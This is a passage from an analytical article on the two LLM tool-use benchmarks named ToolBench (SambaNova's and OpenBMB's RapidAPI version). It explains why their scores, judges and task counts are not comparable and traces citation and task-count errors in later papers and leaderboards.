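The benefit of depth-first search also nearly disappeared, falling from 12.7 points on ToolLLaMA's score in 2024 to 0.1 in 2025. Guo and colleagues suggest that retrying helps less when fewer APIs fail. That is probably only part of the reason, because the 2024 server also supplied responses for broken APIs, and depth-first search still helped a lot there.

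### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers continue to use both the original pass rate and the StableToolBench metrics. *ToolGate*, from January 2026, uses the original metrics to test a system that checks whether the conditions for a call are met before making it, and checks the response before using it. With this system, GPT-5.2 passed 85.5% of the I1 instructions, 93.0% of I2 and 91.8% of I3.

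With ordinary DFSDT, GPT-5.2's pass rates in the same paper average 69.7%. GPT-4 averaged 71.1% with DFSDT in 2023. The tests were probably not equally hard, since otherwise these scores would mean that OpenAI's models had made no progress in more than two years. *ToolGate* refers to the judges only as "LLMs", so it's difficult to say whether the judge, the APIs or something else caused the difference.

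Two other 2026 papers use StableToolBench. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each API a short sequence of codes, and APIs that are useful together can share some of them. A Llama 3 8B model learns to write these codes, so it doesn't need a separate retriever. *ToolOmni* trains a 4-billion-parameter model to search for APIs several times before it uses them.

Both papers also test ToolLLaMA and ToolGen, an earlier model with a separate token for each API. In all of these tests, the system has to find the APIs itself or use a retriever. The averages below are of the I1, I2 and I3 scores in each paper's main results. These scores seem to cover only the three "Inst." sets, because the win rates are consistent with sets of 163, 106 and 61 instructions. Guo's averages cover all six sets.

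| Model | Average in *ToolWeaver* | Average in *ToolOmni* |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA | 21.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGen | 44.8% | 34.4% |
| The paper's own system | 49.8% | 54.1% |

ToolGen is more than 20 points ahead of ToolLLaMA in Fang and colleagues' paper but about nine points behind it in *ToolOmni*. The two papers may have tested different versions of ToolLLaMA, which could explain part of the discrepancy. Fang and colleagues call the model "ToolLlama-2", which could mean the second version of ToolLLaMA or any version built on LLaMA 2. The 43.3% in *ToolOmni* is for the second version. The first version scored 23.7% there, close to the 21.5% Fang and colleagues report, so they may well have tested the first version.

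The two ToolGen models may also differ. Fang's team built theirs on Llama 3 8B, while *ToolOmni* lists a 7B model. *ToolOmni* also used GPT-5 as the judge and allowed no more than six rounds of tool calls. Given these differences, ToolOmni's 54.1% is not evidence that it is better than ToolWeaver.

Even matching averages can conceal different scores on individual test sets. ToolLLaMA-v2 averaged 43.3% on the same three test sets in both Guo's 2024 results and *ToolOmni*. It scored 31.9% on I2-Inst. and 53.6% on I3-Inst. in Guo's results, compared with 46.7% and 40.2% in *ToolOmni*.

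Giving a model the right APIs instead of making it find them can affect its score as much as the choice of judge. In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025), GPT-3.5 passed 62.0% of I1 instructions with the APIs supplied and 50.6% with a general-purpose retriever. In *ToolOmni*, GPT-3.5's average fell from 53.0% to 42.4% with a retriever, but ToolLLaMA-v2's barely changed. Because the drop varies by model, subtracting a fixed number of points can't make two papers' scores comparable.

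Some researchers use only part of the benchmark. For example, *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026) uses just I2-Cat. and I3-Inst. to test a method for planning several searches for tools. With ReAct, the method raised the solvable pass rate of the open model Qwen3-30B by 8 to 9 points over an ordinary retriever. An average over these two sets can't be compared directly with the averages in papers that use the three "Inst." sets.

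| Paper | Test sets | Metric | How the model gets APIs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* | I1 | Original pass rate | Retriever | GPT-3.5: 50.6% |
| *ToolGate* | I1, I2, I3 | Original pass rate | Retriever | GPT-5.2 with ToolGate: 85.5%, 93.0%, 91.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | StableToolBench I1, I2, I3 | Solvable pass rate | Model writes API codes | ToolWeaver: 53.2%, 44.0%, 52.2% |
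| *ToolOmni* | StableToolBench I1, I2, I3 | Solvable pass rate, GPT-5 judge | Repeated searches | ToolOmni: 59.2%, 58.1%, 45.1% |
| *Beyond Single-Shot* | StableToolBench I2-Cat., I3-Inst. | Solvable pass rate | Planned searches | Qwen3-30B: up 8 to 9 points |

Retriever scores have the same problem. One measure is how often the first API a retriever returns is relevant. For OpenBMB's retriever on I3, Fang and colleagues list a published score of 52.0% but got only 28.0% when they ran it themselves. *ToolOmni* gives it 77.5%. Fang's team searched 46,985 APIs, compared with just over 16,000 for *ToolOmni*, and a relevant API is harder to find in a larger pool. The test instructions probably differed too, because 77.5% is not a possible score on the 100 instructions in I3-Inst.

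### Criticism and responses

Some of the strongest criticism comes from *ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tried to reproduce 33 benchmarks for tool use. Five members of its team had also worked on the ToolLLM paper, which introduced this benchmark. *ToLeaP* describes the original ToolBench code as outdated and reports that changes at RapidAPI broke the code's connections to tools. Running ToolLLaMA took the team more than an hour per instruction on average. They left the benchmark out of their automatic testing platform.

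Chen's team also object that StableToolBench "only considers the evaluation of LLaMA-2 or earlier models". This is too sweeping, since the 2024 paper included GPT-4 Turbo. They may have meant that the code didn't support newer open models. If so, others could work around this, as Fang's team did with Llama 3.

Another objection is that ChatGPT wrote many poor instructions. Iskander and colleagues found errors in nearly half of those in the training data. Guo's list of solvable instructions removes many bad test cases, but it doesn't repair the training data or make strange requests more realistic. Some later researchers have cleaned the data themselves. *ToolOmni* used Qwen2.5-32B to check about 33,000 solution paths from the training set before training its own model on them.

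Qin's team cited the judge's agreement with human annotators as evidence that it was reliable, while Guo's team replaced it, first with GPT-4 Turbo and then with GPT-4o. Each new judge may have been more accurate, but it also made the older scores harder to use. The Llama judge from Guo's team could end this cycle if researchers adopted it, but the 2026 papers discussed here still report the original pass rate or the solvable pass rate.

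## Can a score on one ToolBench be compared with a score on the other?

Scores on the two benchmarks cannot be compared. GPT-4 averages 68.8 on SambaNova's leaderboard and passed 71.1% of the instructions with DFSDT in Qin and colleagues' tests on RapidAPI ToolBench, but the two numbers are close only by coincidence. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 67.2 on SambaNova ToolBench, almost level with GPT-4, but 43.1 on RapidAPI ToolBench, 28 points behind it.

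The two benchmarks give models different work and different help, and they score the results differently.

| | SambaNova ToolBench | RapidAPI ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A narrow goal, usually with a stored answer | An instruction written by ChatGPT, often open-ended |
| Help in the prompt | For most tasks, ten function descriptions and three solved examples | The APIs that ChatGPT used to write the instruction |
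| Chance to correct a bad call | Not on six of the eight tasks | Yes |
| Tools per request | One | One to five |
| What counts as success | Meeting the task's own check | A pass from ChatGPT as judge |
| Headline score | Average of six success rates, an overlap score and a reward | Average of six pass rates |

### What the model has to do

Most of SambaNova's requests describe a single result, such as a spreadsheet with 10 in the right cell, but many RapidAPI instructions don't. Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to make three in every ten instructions long and complicated. In one human-written example, a user starting a business wants quotes and words to open a speech, plus news articles about successful entrepreneurs. A stored answer couldn't cover every good reply to that request.

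A RapidAPI instruction may also need several tools, whereas each SambaNova task has just one. But the RapidAPI solutions aren't always longer. Qin and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists an average of 5.9 "reasoning traces" (apparently steps) for SambaNova ToolBench and 4.0 for their own ToolBench. However, nearly two-thirds of the SambaNova examples they counted are shopping records from WebShop, which involve a lot of searching and clicking.

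### How much help the model gets

The leaderboard scores come from prompts with three solved examples, which can make a large difference. GPT-4 scored 62.9 on Google Sheets with the examples and 5.7 with neither examples nor a system prompt. The prompt Qin and colleagues published for finding solutions has general instructions but no solved examples, so a model has to rely on each API's documentation to use it.

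On the other hand, Qin's set-up gives the model more chances to correct mistakes. On most SambaNova tasks, the model's first answer is final. Qin's prompt states that the model can make several attempts, and the model sees the response to each call before making the next, so even with ReAct it can read an error message and correct a misspelt city.

DFSDT, a search method, gives a model even more chances, so the 71.1% is a score for GPT-4 combined with DFSDT. OpenBMB invites people to submit "methods" to its leaderboard and defines the pass rate as success within a limited number of calls to OpenAI's models. SambaNova's leaderboard instead compares models that all get the same kind of prompt.

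### One weather request under both sets of rules

One of SambaNova's sample goals is to get the current weather in Palo Alto in imperial units. This takes a single call, so it would be too simple for RapidAPI ToolBench. The weather example that Qin and colleagues gave ChatGPT has three parts: today's weather, how often it rains in Ohio in September, and news that would help the user understand whether the climate will change soon. A script could check the first two parts, but not the third.

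Suppose ToolEval judged the short Palo Alto request anyway. The invented cases below illustrate the two sets of rules and assume the judge applies its rules correctly.

| What happens | SambaNova ToolBench | RapidAPI ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests imperial units and gives the user the right temperature | Success | Pass |
| The model forgets the units, gets a temperature of 291 kelvin, and tells the user it is about 64°F | Failure | Pass |
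| The model writes the right call but tells the user the wrong temperature | Success | Fail |
| The weather service doesn't reply, and the model gives up after trying every API it has | Failure | Pass |

In the second case, the weather service uses kelvin because the call didn't specify other units. SambaNova's script compares this response with the Fahrenheit response to the stored request and finds that they differ. The model never sees the response in SambaNova's test, so it can't convert the temperature. ToolEval judges the whole attempt, including the final answer, which gave the user the temperature in the right units.

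The third case is the reverse. SambaNova's script checks only the call, so anything the model would have told the user afterwards doesn't count. ToolEval should fail the attempt, because the API returned valid information and the model misreported it.

Each way of scoring suits some purpose. If the response goes straight into another program, the call has to specify the right units, but someone asking a chatbot about the weather cares only about the final answer. The fourth case, which ToolEval passes as a reasonable failure, is harder to defend as a success because the user learns nothing about the weather.

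### Why GPT-4's two scores are so close

GPT-4's average of 68.8 depends heavily on which tasks SambaNova included. GPT-4 scored 0.0 on WebShop and 23.5 on VirtualHome, but averaged 87.8 on the other six tasks, the ones scored by success rate.

On RapidAPI ToolBench, the search method matters just as much. GPT-4 passed 57.2% of the instructions with ReAct, 14 points less than with DFSDT, so a comparison of GPT-4 on the two benchmarks could equally be 87.8 against 57.2. Guo and colleagues found that the live services and the judge's verdicts were unstable too, so a gap of 2.3 points between the two benchmarks means very little.

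### Why text-davinci-003 did so much worse on one of them

Both groups also tested ChatGPT:

| Model | SambaNova leaderboard average | RapidAPI pass rate, ReAct | RapidAPI pass rate, DFSDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 71.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 67.2 | 16.5 | 43.1 |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 56.7 | 40.2 | 64.8 |

Text-davinci-003 is 10.5 points ahead of ChatGPT on SambaNova's leaderboard and more than 20 points behind it on RapidAPI ToolBench. This rules out a simple conversion between the two scores, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a conversion would have to keep the models in the same order. (OpenAI updated ChatGPT and GPT-4 in June 2023, between the two papers, so the groups probably didn't test identical versions. That could explain some of the change in order.)

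Text-davinci-003's drop can't be due only to how the groups calculated their averages. GPT-4's biggest lead over text-davinci-003 on any SambaNova task was 14.3 points, on Tabletop. With DFSDT, its smallest lead on any RapidAPI test set was 16.5 points, on I1-Inst. Its average lead would therefore be larger on RapidAPI ToolBench no matter how the tasks were weighted.

GPT-4's lead was even larger with ReAct, at 40.7 points, so DFSDT didn't cause the gap either. Instructions that need several tools don't fully explain it, because GPT-4 with DFSDT also led by an average of 21.7 points on the three test sets that need only one tool. Its lead with DFSDT was 39.0 points on instructions with several tools from one category (I2), but only 25.0 on those with several tools from one collection (I3).

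That leaves at least four possible causes. One is prompt length. Text-davinci-003 could handle only about 4,000 tokens, and an API response in the ToolLLM tests could take up 1,024 of them, so four long responses would have left no room for anything else. SambaNova's prompts mostly had to fit models with a limit of about 2,000 tokens. But Claude-2 could handle 100,000 tokens and still passed only 22.6% of the instructions with DFSDT, so a model could do badly for other reasons.

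Another possible cause is the format of the calls. In June 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a function-calling feature, which lets a developer describe functions to the model and get calls back in a fixed format. Qin and colleagues used this feature with ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 didn't have it, and they don't explain how they presented the APIs to that model.

Text-davinci-003 may also have been worse at deciding what to do after seeing a response, which most of SambaNova's tasks don't test. On the leaderboard, it did worst relative to GPT-4 on Tabletop, where a model can make several rounds of calls. This fits the explanation, but Tabletop is only one task, with 105 similar cases.

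Finally, the judge may have been too harsh on text-davinci-003, whose solutions weren't part of the human check.

All four would lower text-davinci-003's score on RapidAPI ToolBench, and the published results can't show how much each contributed. Someone could have tested each one separately, for instance by shortening the API responses or having people judge the same answers, but new runs have been impossible since OpenAI withdrew the model in January 2024.

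Very low scores are just as hard to compare. On SambaNova's leaderboard, a 13B version of Alpaca got 62 of the 100 weather requests right and averaged 26.9 overall. Alpaca passed none of the ToolLLM tests. These were probably different versions of Alpaca, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the set-up mattered too. A model shown three similar `curl` commands can get many requests right by copying their format.

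### What the two claims about open models support

Both papers became known for claiming that open models could approach closed ones, but the claims are about different models, trained and tested in different ways.

| | SambaNova's claim | Qin and colleagues' claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | LLaMA-30B, StarCoder and CodeGen, after tuning | ToolLLaMA, built on LLaMA-2 7B |
| Training data | 9,704 samples for the benchmark's eight tasks | 126,486 instruction-solution pairs for RapidAPI services |
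| Main closed rival | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| Result claimed | Competitive on four of eight tasks | Almost on par |
| Tools not used in training | Not tested | Tested |

SambaNova's results are good evidence that a company can tune an open model to use a simple tool the company already has, such as a weather service, about as well as GPT-4 did in May 2023. But SambaNova trained its models on the same tools it tested them on, so the results don't show that a tuned model could use a new tool, or that open models equalled GPT-4 in general.

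Qin and colleagues were more interested in new tools, and their results show no sign that ToolLLaMA did worse just because a tool was new. With DFSDT, it passed 57.0% of new instructions for single tools it had seen in training, 61.0% for new tools from familiar categories, and 62.0% for tools from new categories. For instructions with several tools from one category, it passed 77.0% whether or not the category was new. However, the instructions in these sets weren't necessarily equally hard, and some passes were given for failures judged reasonable.

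Chen and colleagues report that a newer ToolLLaMA, built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on more than 16,000 tools, still had an error rate above 25% on new tools from the same source. They take this as evidence that models fail to generalise what they have learned about tools. The error rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a model can make just as many errors with familiar tools, as the original ToolLLaMA did, judging by its pass rates. The training may have carried over to new tools without making the model reliable with either new or familiar ones.

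The comparison with closed models also depends on DFSDT. Qin and colleagues call ToolLLaMA "only slightly inferior to GPT4", but it trailed GPT4 by 4.4 points with DFSDT and by 28.2 with ReAct. A developer who can't make the extra calls that DFSDT requires is unlikely to get as close to GPT4.

Neither claim is enough to tell how the open models would do on the other benchmark. LLaMA-2 7B, the base model for ToolLLaMA, averages 39.5 on SambaNova's leaderboard without tuning on the eight tasks. ToolLLaMA isn't on the leaderboard, and Qin and colleagues didn't test any of SambaNova's tuned models. The two papers therefore don't contain the scores needed to find out whether training on thousands of RapidAPI services helps a model fill in a spreadsheet.

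Open models did significantly worse than closed ones on a third benchmark, Apple's ToolSandbox. It tests longer conversations with a simulated user, in which one call can change what later calls are able to do, and models have to reach intermediate goals as well as the final one. This result is a good reason not to treat "open models match closed ones at using tools" as a general finding, though it doesn't refute either 2023 claim, because the models and tasks were different.

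Readers can't use the 2023 results to judge the open models of 2026 either. SambaNova's leaderboard stops at models from August 2023, and recent scores on RapidAPI ToolBench aren't comparable with the old ones. Researchers would have to run open and closed models on the same tasks, with the same prompts, tool responses and scoring, to find out whether today's open models trail closed ones and by how much.

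## Where have papers and leaderboards mixed the two up?

Steel.dev's online list of AI benchmarks gives the task count of SambaNova ToolBench, 2,746, for RapidAPI ToolBench. Of four later works that discuss ToolBench, only this one clearly mixes up the two. The other three have different problems, such as ambiguous citations and outdated numbers. Four works are too few to show how common mix-ups are.

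The wrong task count almost certainly comes from a table in the ToolLLM paper that lists both benchmarks side by side.

### The table with both benchmarks

Qin and colleagues compare their dataset with four earlier ones in a table. In the later version of their paper, two columns are headed "ToolBench". An early version has only one such column, because SambaNova's benchmark is labeled "T-Bench" there.

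The early version still gives 12,657 examples for RapidAPI ToolBench, so Qin's team probably wrote it before the update at the end of August 2023. They therefore seem to have known about SambaNova's benchmark by that summer. They may have shortened its name to avoid two ToolBenches in one table. Lack of space is a less likely reason, since the next column's heading, "ToolAlpaca", is longer than "ToolBench". The later version uses SambaNova's name for its benchmark, which is more accurate but makes the columns easier to confuse.

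| | RapidAPI ToolBench | SambaNova ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world APIs | Yes | Yes |
| Real API responses | Yes | Yes |
| Requests that need several tools | Yes | No |
| API retrieval | Yes | No |
| Multi-step reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | 3,451 | 8 |
| APIs | 16,464 | 232 |
| Instances | 12,657, later 126,486 | 2,746 |
| Real API calls | 37,204, later 469,585 | 0 |
| Average reasoning traces | 4.1, later 4.0 | 5.9 |

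### How Qin's team got 232 and 2,746

*On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* lists the number of functions, examples and test cases for each task, but not the totals. Adding them up gives exactly the numbers in Qin's table. In these sums, the tasks are in the order OpenWeather, The Cat API, Home Search, Trip Booking, Google Sheets, VirtualHome, WebShop and Tabletop:

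- API functions: 9 + 6 + 15 + 20 + 108 + 40 + 2 + 32 = 232
- Test cases: 100 + 100 + 100 + 120 + 70 + 100 + 100 + 105 = 795
- Demonstration examples: 18 + 12 + 10 + 11 + 10 + 83 + (1,533 + 200) + 74 = 1,951
- Instances: 795 + 1,951 = 2,746

The numbers in brackets are the sizes of WebShop's Long and Short sets of examples. The 200 Short examples are shortened copies of records in the Long set. Without them, the total would be 2,546.

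WebShop is only one of eight tasks but accounts for two-thirds of the 2,746 instances. The total includes VirtualHome's 83 household activities but not the 512 different solutions that SambaNova collected for them. It is therefore a poor guide to how much material the benchmark has for each task.

A bigger problem is that the two instance counts measure different things. Qin and colleagues present the table as a comparison of instruction-tuning datasets, and for their own dataset they counted training examples. For SambaNova's, they counted the test cases plus the examples SambaNova puts in prompts. They left out the 9,704 samples SambaNova used to tune its models, which are the closest equivalent to their own training data.

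| | SambaNova ToolBench | RapidAPI ToolBench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances in Qin's table | 2,746 | 126,486 | 1 to 46 |
| Training examples | 9,704 | 126,486 | 1 to 13 |
| Test cases | 795 | 1,100 | 1 to 1.4 |

RapidAPI ToolBench has the larger training dataset and covers far more services, but its test set is only slightly larger than SambaNova's. Qin's table does not make it clear that the test sets are so close in size.

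### What the yes-or-no rows leave out

Qin's table marks SambaNova ToolBench as using real-world APIs. That is true of the OpenWeather, Cat API and Google Sheets tasks, but the other five are simulations.

| | Functions | Demonstration examples | Test cases | Total instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks on real services | 123 | 40 | 270 | 310 |
| Five simulated tasks | 109 | 1,911 | 525 | 2,436 |
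| All eight tasks | 232 | 1,951 | 795 | 2,746 |

The real services supply just over half of the functions, but only a third of the test cases and 11% of the instances. A reader who sees "yes" next to 2,746 instances could easily assume that they all involve real services.

The table also lists real API responses for SambaNova ToolBench but zero real API calls, which looks like a contradiction. Qin and colleagues don't explain it, but they probably counted only the calls that researchers made and recorded while building each dataset. During testing, SambaNova's scripts do run the calls that a model writes for the three real services, so the zero doesn't mean that the scripts only compare text.

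The "no" for API retrieval is debatable too. Xu and colleagues include a retriever in their general procedure, and in their tests it chose ten function descriptions each for Google Sheets and VirtualHome. Qin's team may have meant retrieval from a large collection, like the thousands of APIs their own retriever searches. Choosing ten functions from 108 is a much smaller task, but a retriever can still make mistakes.

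The "no" for requests that need several tools is correct, and it is one of the most useful ways to tell the benchmarks apart. The "yes" for multi-step reasoning is less useful because it applies to only two of SambaNova's tasks, WebShop and Tabletop.

### Steel.dev's task count

Steel.dev's page is clearly about RapidAPI ToolBench. It credits the benchmark to OpenBMB, dates it to July 2023, describes 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI in 49 categories, and lists pass rate and win rate as the evaluation methods. But it gives the task count as 2,746.

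Whoever compiled the entry most likely took the total of 2,746 from the wrong column of Qin's table, or copied it from someone who had. SambaNova's paper doesn't give that total. The page also lists 126,486 instructions, 469,585 API calls and an average of 4.0 reasoning traces, which all match the later version of Qin's table, where both columns have the heading "ToolBench".

RapidAPI ToolBench's main test has 1,100 instructions, not 2,746. The larger number would make the test seem two and a half times as large as it is and its results more precise. If the instructions were a simple random sample, a pass rate of 71.1% would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points with 1,100 instructions, compared with 1.7 points with 2,746. The larger number would also lead people to overestimate the cost of running the benchmark, because both the tested model and the judge cost money for each instruction.

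Steel.dev's entry for the top score is also wrong. It lists a "~60% pass rate" for "GPT-4 (ToolLLaMA)", as if these were one model, but the same page later correctly gives GPT-4 with DFSDT a pass rate of 71.1%. The 60% doesn't seem to come from SambaNova, whose leaderboard gives GPT-4 an average of 68.8. It could be GPT-4's pass rate on I1-Inst. alone or ToolLLaMA's average win rate, both of which were 60.0%.

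None of the four works credits SambaNova with the RapidAPI data, credits OpenBMB with the eight tasks, or averages scores from both benchmarks. *ToolChain* and *API-BLEND*, which worked directly with some of SambaNova's tasks, also credited the right benchmark. People who have handled the data may be less likely to confuse the two than people who compile summaries, but this is a guess from a handful of cases.

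### One name, two citations

In *MTU-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce a benchmark for conversations in which a model may need several tools over several turns. Their overview of earlier work cites "ToolBench (Xu et al., 2023; Qin et al., 2023b)". A reader could take this to mean one benchmark described in two papers, but their bibliography shows that the first is SambaNova's paper and the second is *ToolLLM*.

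This is ambiguous but not wrong. A few lines later, Wang and colleagues correctly attribute weaknesses to earlier works. They list SambaNova's paper, but not *ToolLLM*, among the works that lack requests needing several tools. They list *ToolLLM*, but not SambaNova's paper, among those that rely on GPT models as judges, and also criticise *ToolLLM* for instructions that don't match real users' needs. They evidently knew these were different benchmarks, but writing "the ToolBench of Xu et al. and the ToolBench of Qin et al." would have made this clear to readers.

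The complaint about users' needs could easily be attached to the wrong benchmark. Qin and colleagues had already made almost the same complaint, writing that earlier datasets, including SambaNova's, "cannot effectively address real human needs". Someone who repeats the criticism and names only "ToolBench" could mean either benchmark. Wang and colleagues' version is more specific because it refers to instructions that a model generated from API descriptions.

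### "Qin et al., 2023b" means different papers

Citation labels can be just as confusing as the name. When a paper cites several works by the same first author from the same year, it adds letters to the year, and those letters apply only within that paper's bibliography.

| Label | Meaning in the ToolLLM paper | Meaning in *MTU-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| Qin et al., 2023a | *WebCPM*, on web search for answering questions in Chinese | *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* |
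| Qin et al., 2023b | *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* | *ToolLLM* |
| SambaNova's paper | Xu et al., 2023b | Xu et al., 2023 |

"Qin et al., 2023b" therefore refers to the paper that introduced RapidAPI ToolBench when Wang and colleagues use it, but to an earlier paper when Qin and colleagues do. Copying a sentence and its citation label from one paper into another without checking the bibliography can change which work the sentence credits.

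The citation "Qin et al., 2023" is no clearer without a letter after the year, because it could refer to either *ToolLLM* or *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, which is the correct paper to cite for the BMTools release. Xu and colleagues also cite *Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, as earlier work on tool benchmarks. They couldn't have meant *ToolLLM*, which came out two months after their own paper.

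Some texts mention ToolBench without a citation. Chen and colleagues first mention it this way when they explain why they couldn't add it to their testing platform, although they cite a source for it later. Readers can still tell which ToolBench they mean, because the same passage mentions RapidAPI and ToolLLaMA. A missing citation would matter more in a table of scores headed only "ToolBench".

### Old numbers and different definitions

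A strange number can also come from an early version of a paper rather than from the other ToolBench. In a table of earlier datasets, *MTU-Bench*, by Wang and colleagues, lists *ToolLLM* with 12,657 dialogues, about a tenth of the 126,486 examples usually given for it. The smaller number matches the early version of Qin's paper and was long out of date when *MTU-Bench* appeared at a conference in 2025. Wang's numbers for APIBench and ToolAlpaca also match those in Qin's table, so Wang's team may have copied several rows from the early version.

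The same table gives *ToolLLM* 16,464 tools, but Qin and colleagues count 16,464 APIs and only 3,451 tools. Wang's team seem to have treated each API as a tool, and they did the same for APIBench, which has 1,645 APIs but only three tools in Qin's count. This definition is reasonable if a model chooses among individual functions, but it makes RapidAPI ToolBench look about 121 times as large as *MTU-Bench*, which has 136 tools. By Qin's definition, it would be about 25 times as large.

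"Real-world" also has two meanings. Qin and colleagues mark their dataset as having real-world APIs, while Wang and colleagues mark it as not real-world. Both are right, because the APIs belong to real services, but Wang's team used the term for conversations taken from real-world scenarios, and ChatGPT wrote the dataset's requests. Wang's table doesn't include SambaNova's tasks.

It is also unclear which version of ToolLLaMA earned the 66.7% average pass rate with DFSDT that both versions of the ToolLLM paper report. In the early version, Qin and colleagues stress that they fine-tuned the model on "merely 12k+ instances", whereas the later version presents the same score alongside the larger dataset. Steel.dev credits the score to the second version of ToolLLaMA, but it may belong to the first, since the early paper already reported it. Anyone comparing a new model with ToolLLaMA therefore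 needs to know which version was tested, as well as which benchmark was used.

### A description that fits neither benchmark

Barua (2024), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents through the Lens of Large Language Models*, first describes RapidAPI ToolBench correctly, including its 16,464 APIs, three construction stages, and ToolLLaMA. The review then credits *ToolLLM* with providing "fully functional websites from common domains", which neither ToolBench has. SambaNova's ToolBench includes WebShop, a simulated online shop, but that is only one site, and Barua doesn't mention SambaNova's benchmark here.

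The description does fit WebArena, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Barua discusses WebArena in the section just before the one on *ToolLLM*, and both sections end with the same words about "the development of more robust and capable agents". Barua most likely reused a passage about WebArena and changed the name. The description of *ToolLLM* is therefore wrong, but the shared name ToolBench did not cause the error.

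The difference matters when correcting such errors. Using distinct names for the two ToolBenches could have prevented Steel.dev's mistake, but not Barua's.

### How to tell which ToolBench a text means

The bibliography is the best place to start, because the title or preprint number of the cited paper usually shows which ToolBench is meant. The author and year alone are often not enough. If there is no citation, other details in the text can help, though none is fully reliable.

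| Clue | SambaNova ToolBench | RapidAPI ToolBench | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited paper | *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* | *ToolLLM* | The writer may have cited the wrong paper |
| Repository | sambanova/toolbench | OpenBMB/ToolBench | Before 27 July 2023, OpenBMB's address led to the BMTools release |
| Names of tasks or test sets | Home Search, Trip Booking, Google Sheets | I1, I2, I3 (or G1, G2, G3) | StableToolBench also uses I1 to I3 |
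| Metrics | Success rate, executability, LCS | Pass rate, win rate | Other benchmarks use similar names |
| Size | 8 tasks, 232 functions, 795 test cases | 3,451 tools, 16,464 APIs, 1,100 test instructions | Writers copy numbers from the wrong column or an old version |

Home Search and Trip Booking are better evidence that a paper used SambaNova's ToolBench than WebShop, VirtualHome or Tabletop, which SambaNova adapted from earlier research and which other papers may use on their own. Weather requests don't distinguish the two benchmarks, because both have them. The labels I1 to I3 show that the instructions come from RapidAPI ToolBench, but not whether the scores follow the original rules or those of StableToolBench.

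Metric names are the weakest clue to which ToolBench a paper means. Wang and colleagues write that Qin and colleagues focus only on "overall success rates". The citation is to *ToolLLM*, which calls its measure a pass rate, but a reader going by the metric's name would think of SambaNova's ToolBench. *MTU-Bench* also has its own success rate, which requires every turn of a conversation to be free of errors.

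The safest way to tell which ToolBench a page describes is to find at least two details that agree. On Steel.dev's page, the maker, number of APIs and metrics match RapidAPI ToolBench and only the task count matches SambaNova's, so the task count is the detail most likely to be wrong.

Three sentences from published papers show how the test works in practice:

The phrase "showing competitiveness with GPT-4 APIs in 4 out of 8 ToolBench tasks" refers to SambaNova ToolBench, which has eight tasks, whereas RapidAPI ToolBench has six test sets and thousands of tools. The mention of GPT-4 doesn't help tell them apart, because both groups compared open models with it. The phrase comes from Xu and colleagues' paper on SambaNova ToolBench, which confirms the identification.

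**"Its dependency on online services (e.g., RapidAPI) caused tool connection failures after updates."** This refers to RapidAPI ToolBench, because it names RapidAPI. "Online services" alone could describe either benchmark, since SambaNova's tasks include live weather and spreadsheet services. In the same passage, Chen and colleagues also discuss how slowly ToolLLaMA runs, which is a second clue.

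*MTU-Bench*, by Wang and colleagues, uses one name for both benchmarks when it cites "ToolBench (Xu et al., 2023; Qin et al., 2023b)." The phrase includes no task names, metrics or sizes to distinguish them, but the bibliography lists SambaNova's paper for the first citation and *ToolLLM* for the second. To tell which benchmark a particular criticism in *MTU-Bench* is about, readers have to check the citation next to it.
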